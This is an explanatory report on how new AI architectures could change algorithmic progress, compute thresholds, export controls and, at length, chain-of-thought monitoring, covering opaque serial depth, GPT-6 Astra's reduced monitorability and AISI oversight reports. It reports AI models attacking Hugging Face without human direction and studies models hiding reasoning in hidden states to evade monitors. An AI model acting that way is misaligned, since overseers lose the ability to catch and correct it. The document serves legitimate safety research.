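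New methods may already have sped up progress once. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They also found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, but that was months before the first reasoning model, and their test wrongly detected a break in the trend in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

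The trend also depends on continued growth in computation. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the transformer comparison, found that most past gains in training efficiency came from methods that help more at larger scales. If developers stopped increasing computation, those gains would stop growing too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of algorithmic progress forward. The Rosetta Stone estimate assumes the same rate at every scale, because there was too little data to test whether the rate varies.

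### What Anthropic's figures add

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

In the Rosetta Stone figures, algorithms account for about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or slightly more than half. Kaplan's account suggests a larger share. But neither source shows how much of the gain came from architecture, because "algorithmic progress" also includes better data, a point made by the research organisation Epoch AI.

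Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but the rest could pay for far more experiments than the size of the final training runs suggests.

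Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computation})^{0.45}$$

With these exponents, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if the computation for experiments stays the same. Finding a new architecture could therefore take a lot of computation, even if training it takes little.

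### Forecasts based on the brain

Other forecasts start from the brain instead of past models. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses four methods to estimate how many operations per second would be enough. One method counts spikes. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, so if neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

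In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* counts only how often signals cross connections in the brain, about 18 to 640 trillion times a second, so it doesn't have to estimate how much arithmetic each spike is worth.

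Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such figures in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this under several assumptions, and when someone could afford it. The simplest assumption is that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra gave this estimate 5 per cent of the weight and gave most of the weight to larger estimates for training brain-sized networks with the methods of the time. The forecast's median date was around 2050, which Cotra moved to around 2040 two years later.

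The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that knowing how much computation the brain does helps little in predicting how much an unknown artificial method would need, or when someone will find it. A single H100 already performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a thousand of them could supply 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, enough computing power has been available for years, and any remaining gap between AI and people comes from the methods.

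The estimates suggest how much room for improvement there might be, but they vary widely. At the low end, the brain performs 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a lifetime, 10,000 times fewer than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup>. At the high end, it performs 10<sup>26</sup>, which implies no room for improvement. Knowing that the brain runs on 20 watts doesn't narrow this range, because that figure measures energy use, not how efficiently the brain learns.

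### A sudden jump on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a new method to cause a much sharper break. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Most of the cortex also seems to run a single learning algorithm, repeated many times.

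Byrnes guesses that a system using this algorithm could reach human level after training from scratch on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. He also thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of research, over two years, to get from a method that seems irrelevant to one that far exceeds people. Byrnes argues that language models advance quickly at first because they imitate human text, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Most of the difficulty would therefore be in getting it to do anything impressive, and a system that could reach human level could soon go beyond it.

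This is a very large jump relative to the trend. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is 40,000 times less than 10<sup>26</sup> and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a human lifetime. At sixfold yearly progress, a 40,000-fold reduction would take about six years.

Critics reply that an incomplete and inefficient version would come first. Companies with large data centres could make up for its weaknesses with more computation and combine it with language models, so they would have a powerful system well before anyone could train one on a gaming GPU. This is the strongest reply, because it doesn't depend on how the brain works. Such an early version would make a warning period more likely, but the new method could still bring rapid progress.

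The way the brain evolved is also a reason to expect gradual progress. Each small change usually had to be useful on its own, so copying only some of the brain's methods should already help. Byrnes answers that partial versions would attract little attention because language models can already do so much. He could be right, but only if the last few methods supply most of the benefit.

Experience with other architectures gives the critics only weak support. The best-tested alternatives to the transformer have brought gains of less than twofold, but they are all trained by gradient descent on text, and Byrnes expects a different kind of learning. Progress in language models is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, but the leading models now solve research problems in mathematics and complete long programming tasks. Language models may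 therefore help researchers find a new method earlier, and they would also leave the world better prepared for it.

### Cheaper energy is different from better learning

Neuromorphic hardware is often discussed alongside such forecasts, but its main expected benefit is lower energy use. If a new chip cut the energy needed to run a model tenfold and left training unchanged, the compute-equivalent gain would be 1, which means the chip would be equivalent to no increase in training compute.

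The effect on cost could also be small. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and 10 cents of that pays for electricity, a tenfold cut in electricity use saves 9 cents, or less than 5 per cent. The saving matters more where electricity supply limits a data centre, because with enough of the new chips the operator could generate ten times as many tokens from the same power.

Suppose a data centre uses half its power to run models and half to train them. If running the same models took a tenth as much power, it would use 5 per cent of the total instead of 50, leaving 95 per cent for training. With enough additional GPUs, the company could do 1.9 times as much training, which is equivalent to about four months of algorithmic progress at a rate of sixfold a year. A tenfold improvement in learning would be equivalent to about 15 months of progress.

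If inference used less energy, a company could run more AI agents, which could also speed up research. If agents did all the research and the company ran ten times as many, progress in Tadepalli's model would be up to 3.5 times as fast. The full speedup would require electricity to be the only limit on the number of agents. Reinforcement learning would benefit too, because models generate many answers during this stage of training. An energy saving could therefore affect forecasts considerably, but the effect would depend entirely on how people used the extra capacity.

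### Thresholds for training computation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California law has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*.

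Suppose a model would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train with today's methods. An architecture ten times as efficient would produce an equally capable model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. An architecture 77 times as efficient would need about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below both.

Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. At the sixfold rate, a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability would have to fall tenfold every 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with existing models, which would shorten the interval to 7 to 10 months. The estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computation for their capability.

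Anthropic's figures show that leading developers don't always stay above the thresholds, although they might if they used a more efficient design to train better models instead of cheaper ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026, but McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

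David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this lower limit would burden smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Four days later, McCandlish gave the much lower figure for most Claude models. California's revenue test addresses part of Sacks's objection, since small developers avoid the heaviest duties no matter how much computation they use.

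The rules are also somewhat flexible. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it can change the threshold. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. These provisions can deal with gradual progress, but a sudden gain could reach many developers before anyone acts.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres face a similar problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that one such proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that only monitored data centres could use them. If frontier models need less computation than expected, this assumption may fail sooner. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may still have needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.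 In Byrnes's scenario, tens of thousands of groups could train a dangerous system, and monitoring data centres would help only a little.

### How to count operations on event-driven hardware

Thresholds assume that people agree on what counts as an operation. Consider a spiking network with a billion weights that runs for four time steps at a spike rate of 0.1. The number of operations for one forward pass depends on the method of counting:

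| What is counted | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| A multiplication and an addition for every weight at every step | 8 billion |
| The same for an equivalent quantised network, which needs one pass | 2 billion |
| Only the additions triggered by spikes | 0.4 billion |

The largest figure is 20 times the smallest, a wider gap than the one between the European and Californian thresholds. The gap would probably be smaller for a whole training run, because the backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the work and surrogate gradients also flow through silent neurons near their firing threshold. If a chip could skip work only in the forward pass, the total would fall by about a third.

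The laws also differ in which operations they count. California's law counts integer operations, so it would include additions of whole-number weights. The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a model trained entirely in whole numbers would have no operations to count. For now the problem is theoretical, because developers train large spiking models on GPUs with floating-point arithmetic.

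For a spiking network, the simplest rule to check would count every connection at every time step, since it needs only the architecture, the number of steps and the amount of data. Counting only the operations a chip performs would require records of its spikes. Looped transformers are easier to handle, but an outsider estimating compute at six operations per weight per token has to count the repeated layers on every pass. Otherwise, the estimate for a model that runs all its layers twice will be half the true figure.

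### Export controls on chips

US export controls apply to hardware, so they don't depend on how a particular model's operations are counted. Since October 2023, they have used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,840. The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area.

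The measure is based on dense multiply-accumulates, so it is unclear how well it would reflect the performance of a chip that adds weights only when spikes arrive. Such a chip could do useful work with far fewer operations. If neuromorphic chips became competitive for large models, regulators would need a different measure. The present limits don't restrict the spiking systems built so far, none of which can train a leading model.

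An architecture can also change which existing chips are useful. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market with less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth. A standard transformer benefits from that bandwidth when it generates text, but a text diffusion model would benefit less because it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory.

Better methods can partly make up for weaker chips. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, compared with 30.8 million on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's result partly to compressed attention and a mixture of experts. But the most important of these innovations work best at large scale, so companies with more chips benefit more from them. Chip controls would weaken much more if a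 new architecture brought its largest gains on small systems, as Byrnes expects.

### Measures that don't rely on operations

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record all their GPU-hours and report how many go to improving capabilities. This record would include the experiments that a threshold for a single training run misses. It would also avoid counting individual operations, though hours on a neuromorphic chip would still have to be converted to GPU-hours. A more efficient architecture would let a company make more progress in the same number of GPU-hours.

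Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not exceed a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A more efficient architecture would still be subject to this kind of limit and would reach it sooner. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and it is hard to compare across different kinds of model. A text diffusion model usually gives only an upper bound on its loss, and a joint-embedding model that predicts summaries of video has no text loss at all.

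## What a change of architecture would do to monitoring and safety evidence

Limits like the one Pachocki proposed depend on how well companies can monitor their models. Much of today's monitoring consists of reading the chain of thought, usually with a second language model that flags suspicious passages. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

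In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. An architecture that moves more of the reasoning into hidden states would weaken this kind of evidence.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

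*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standard transformer can't reason for long without writing, because results from the upper layers can return to the bottom of the network only through a written token. In an 80-layer network, a hidden calculation can therefore run through at most 80 layers, however long the text is. A calculation that needs 800 layers has to pass through at least nine written tokens.

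This argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues rely on pre-training for that second claim. A model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words with their ordinary meanings.

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently, and monitors have caught misbehaviour by reading it. Further training could remove this tendency. The need to write out reasoning that a model cannot do silently is more robust because it comes from the architecture.

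Even so, a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. A model that does more hidden computation per token can do more tasks this way. Korbak and colleagues therefore list new architectures among the threats to monitoring, along with heavier reinforcement learning and training that directly rewards certain kinds of written reasoning.

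### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative. It describes a model's computation as a circuit in which each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three rounds, because the first round leaves four sums, the second two and the third one. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through readable text. Operations in the same round run in parallel, so adding more of them doesn't increase the depth.

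The measure builds on complexity theory. Most theorists believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size, even one that does many steps in parallel. A model with little hidden depth should therefore struggle to plan much before it writes something down.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, defines more exactly what counts as readable. A token counts as readable if pre-training gave it its meaning and later training didn't turn it into a code for some other kind of data. The depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes the text illegible, so a company can calculate the depth before training begins.

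For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where the brackets round up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer does this across its width three times: to compute queries, keys and values, to combine the attention heads, and to expand the list in the feed-forward step. Shrinking the list again requires a sum over four times the width, which adds 2 to the logarithm. Matching a query with a key of 128 numbers takes 7 rounds, and smaller operations account for the other 8. Mixing values from the whole text adds log<sub>2</sub> *S*.

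For a 60-layer network with a width of 8,192 and a text of 2<sup>20</sup> tokens (about a million), the two logarithms are 13 and 20. Each layer has a depth of 52 + 20 + 17 = 89, so the network has a depth of 5,340. Doubling the width would add only 4 per layer. Running all the layers four times raises the network's depth to 21,360, and 1,000 hidden reasoning steps raise it to 5.34 million. In Sheffield and colleagues' calculations, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

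Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it evenly between larger models and more data, depth would rise by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take more than three years to match the depth gained by running every layer twice, and more than 30 years to match 1,000 hidden steps.

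### Where the alternatives fall

Redwood Research has classified most of the alternatives by how they affect depth. The table applies its rules to the 60-layer example.

| Design | What passes between steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Text | 5,340 |
| Token-only diffusion, as in LLaDA and Dream | Text | 5,340 |
| Mamba or delta-rule layers | Text and a memory with simple updates | Moderately higher |
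| Looped transformer, four passes | Hidden states within each token | 21,360 |
| Diffusion with hidden states, 12 passes | Text and hidden states | 64,080 |
| Coconut, 1,000 hidden steps | Hidden states | 5.34 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 10,000 written tokens | Text and hidden states | 53.4 million |

A classic recurrent network has to process tokens in order, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth limit that grows in proportion to the length of the text and would exceed 13 million for a million tokens. Redwood Research rates Mamba, another recurrent network, only moderately deeper than a transformer, because a program can merge Mamba's steps in pairs and cover 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) tokens in 20 rounds.

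The delta rule adds more depth. Merging two of its steps requires multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices, which adds about 8 to the depth. By this rough calculation, 20 rounds of merging add about 160 to a layer's depth, compared with 89 for a whole layer of the standard transformer. This helps explain why Kimi K3 has unusually high depth per layer. Sheffield and colleagues consider K3 somewhat concerning for monitoring, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

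Token-only diffusion may be harder to monitor than its low depth suggests. Redwood Research expects its reasoning to be less legible than an ordinary chain of thought, because the model works on many tokens at once and the unfinished drafts may look garbled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that even a readable draft may show only how far the calculation has got, whereas a chain of thought often explains how the model reached its answer.

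### Spiking networks

Redwood Research's examples don't include spiking networks, so their place on the scale has to be inferred from the definition. In SpikingBrain2.0, the spikes only re-encode the activations of a quantised network. They add no depth, because depth depends on the function the network computes, not on how a chip carries it out. The model's linear attention adds some depth, but it would do so without spikes too.

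Other spiking networks build up a membrane potential over several time steps and reset it for each token. A path through such a network can move up a layer or forward a time step, but it cannot return to a lower layer. In a network with 60 layers and four time steps, moving forward in time adds at most three steps to the path, so the depth hardly changes.

If the potentials persist from one token to the next, depth could rise sharply. The firing threshold makes each update nonlinear, so in general a program can't merge the steps in pairs as it does for Mamba. At four steps per token, a text of 2<sup>20</sup> tokens would allow a chain of about 4.2 million updates. This figure would overstate the amount of hidden reasoning, because each update changes only one number and a leak makes old inputs fade. A network with connections among neurons in the same layer could carry much more information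 along such a chain.

### Flaws in the measure

The depth measure can produce false alarms, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. Each of its 61 layers repeats two small normalisation procedures many times. Each procedure adds 100 to the depth per layer, for a total of 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200. But each works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

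The measure can also miss a real danger. If many AI agents exchanged hidden states instead of text, they could do far more unreadable work together, yet the longest path might grow only a little. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the largest number of operations a group of models can carry out without communicating through readable text.

Nobody can calculate the minimum depth of a large network exactly, so all published figures are upper limits. They also depend on how researchers count. For the Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. Comparing two networks is therefore meaningful only if their depths were counted the same way.

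Equal depth doesn't mean equal ability either. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, running the same layers four times quadrupled their depth but helped only about as much as having 1.9 times as many weights.

### Astra and the dispute over its cause

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. It found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

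In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with a drop in monitorability, since a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But if the flags came from reading the model's reasoning, that drop could account for part of the improvement.

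AISI tested more directly what Astra can do without written working, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test managed problems that would take about six minutes. Korbak and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and this result suggests that a task must now be considerably harder to fall into that group.

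OpenAI researchers, including Tomek Korbak, attribute the drop in monitorability to greater capability. Pachocki wrote that monitorability was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model would also need fewer written steps. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike (2026) sees no reason why 32 layers run twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

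Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth may have contributed significantly. Pachocki's statement compares Astra with GPT-4, but OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. In that case, depth could have doubled or tripled in a single generation. A drop in depth after GPT-4 is plausible because mixtures of experts tend to be shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights.

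Arike also cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing. Doubling the layers would then lengthen the task about sixfold, close to the increase from 6 to 40 minutes. This only weakly supports Redwood's view, because the estimate comes from open-weight models that also differed in other ways, and Arike expects repeated layers to help less than additional ones.

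OpenAI could do much to settle the dispute by publishing the depth of both Sol and Astra. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in the number of passes. Without either, the evidence shows that monitoring became harder, but not how much of the change came from architecture.

### The AI Security Institute's reports

AISI had warned of such a decline in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, identifies four things that overseers can examine: a model's activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that current methods largely work but depend on conditions that are likely to deteriorate. The report describes more than 20 ways this could happen. The experts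 disagreed about whether hidden reasoning would replace written reasoning, but if it did, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.

The follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, recent models had more control over what they wrote in their reasoning, though they struggled to maintain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI found this when it gave the models explicit instructions, and has no figures for how often models control their reasoning in this way in ordinary use.

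The trend extends beyond Astra, which supports the view that growing capability is at least part of the cause. But capability and architecture overlap as explanations, because additional passes are one way to make a model more capable.

### Which tools carry over

Behavioural tests work whether a network uses attention, loops or spikes, because the evaluator gives the system a task, records what it does and checks the result. Software that limits which files or websites an AI agent can reach also works with any architecture.

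Test scores would be harder to interpret if models wrote down less of their reasoning, because evaluators often read the chain of thought to find out whether a model recognised a test or whether a fault in the test explains its behaviour. Evaluators also need to test a looped model at every number of passes its developer plans to use, because extra passes can give it abilities it lacked with fewer passes.

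A safety test of a parent model is useful evidence about a model converted from it, but does not replace testing the converted model directly. Conversion and further training changed SpikingBrain2.0's scores, and may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

Interpretability methods, which examine activations and weights, depend more on the architecture. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to detect, for example, whether the model is writing a statement it has learned is false. In a looped network, the same layer produces different activations on each pass, so a probe trained on activations from the first pass may fail on the second.

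Researchers can recover something close to an attention pattern from linear layers, because even with gates and the delta rule, a layer's output is a weighted sum of the earlier values. The weights show how much each earlier token contributed, but they can be negative and needn't add up to one, which makes them harder to interpret than the shares that softmax produces.

Tests of interpretability methods on recurrent language models have been encouraging. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV models. The first steers a model's output by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, the second reads the prediction forming in the middle layers, and the third looks for correct answers inside models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. Most worked, and using the models' compressed memory improved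 some of them.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) found that facts affect Mamba's activations in much the same places as in a transformer, and that an editing method designed for transformers could insert new facts. Both studies used models far smaller than Kimi K3. They show that existing tools can still be useful when the type of layer changes, but not that these tools can find a hidden plan in a leading model.

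There is much less evidence for spiking networks, and much of it concerns images. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks Using Inter-Spike Intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) introduced a method that uses the time between spikes to show which parts of a picture a network responds to. This falls far short of explaining a language model's reasoning. Models like SpikingBrain2.0 should be easier to examine, because researchers can apply tools made for ordinary networks to the equivalent quantised network.

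DiffusionGemma is a harder test because it carries hidden states from one pass to the next. Engels and colleagues argue in their June 2026 transparency study that interpretability methods can often reveal what these states encode. The design probably helps, because part of what the model passes on is a mix of token embeddings. Researchers can use this mix to list the candidate words at each position, which they can't do with Coconut's hidden states.

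Redwood Research doubts that methods of this kind can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expects them to become less effective as models grow. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could be used to oversee AI agents reliably. For now, a company that gave up readable reasoning would lose a method that already catches misbehaviour, and the replacements may not catch it.

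### Reporting depth, and the case against fixed limits

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the depth of their most capable models and let outsiders verify what they report. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Verifiers might not need to see the architecture, since interviews and a way for employees to report false statements could be enough. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which would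 reveal less about its design and make differences in how companies count depth matter less.

The proposal has two other parts. Companies would regularly share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, who would run their own experiments and publish the findings. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they develop new architectures. Korbak and colleagues had already suggested that developers document any decision to use an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor.

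A useful report on a looped model would give both its current depth and the greatest depth at which it still performs well. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's paper, warns that the number of passes could be a "dial" that a company sets low for now and could easily turn up. Geiping and colleagues' model, for example, runs with up to 64 passes.

A fixed limit on depth is harder to justify because its effect depends on how operations are counted. Fabien Roger of Anthropic once proposed that a model counts as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. Roger put one pass through GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the limit would allow 250 passes. Under Redwood's formula, GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, has a depth of 8,064, so the same limit would allow only 12 passes.

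Geoffrey Irving of AISI objects to any generous limit. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and that existing transformers may already be too deep. A limit low enough to be useful could therefore rule out ordinary models, and a higher one could give false reassurance.

Astra illustrates the second problem, because a rule that allowed up to twice the depth of GPT-4 would have permitted it even though its monitorability fell. Companies could also meet a limit on depth while training their models in ways that make the text less informative. A further rule requiring the text to look clear might make this worse, because it would reward companies for training models to write tidy reasoning, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the models reach their answers.

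OpenAI has instead said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but it hasn't said what the limit is. A limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning would target the danger more directly than a limit on depth. But a company can measure this ability only after training the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities.
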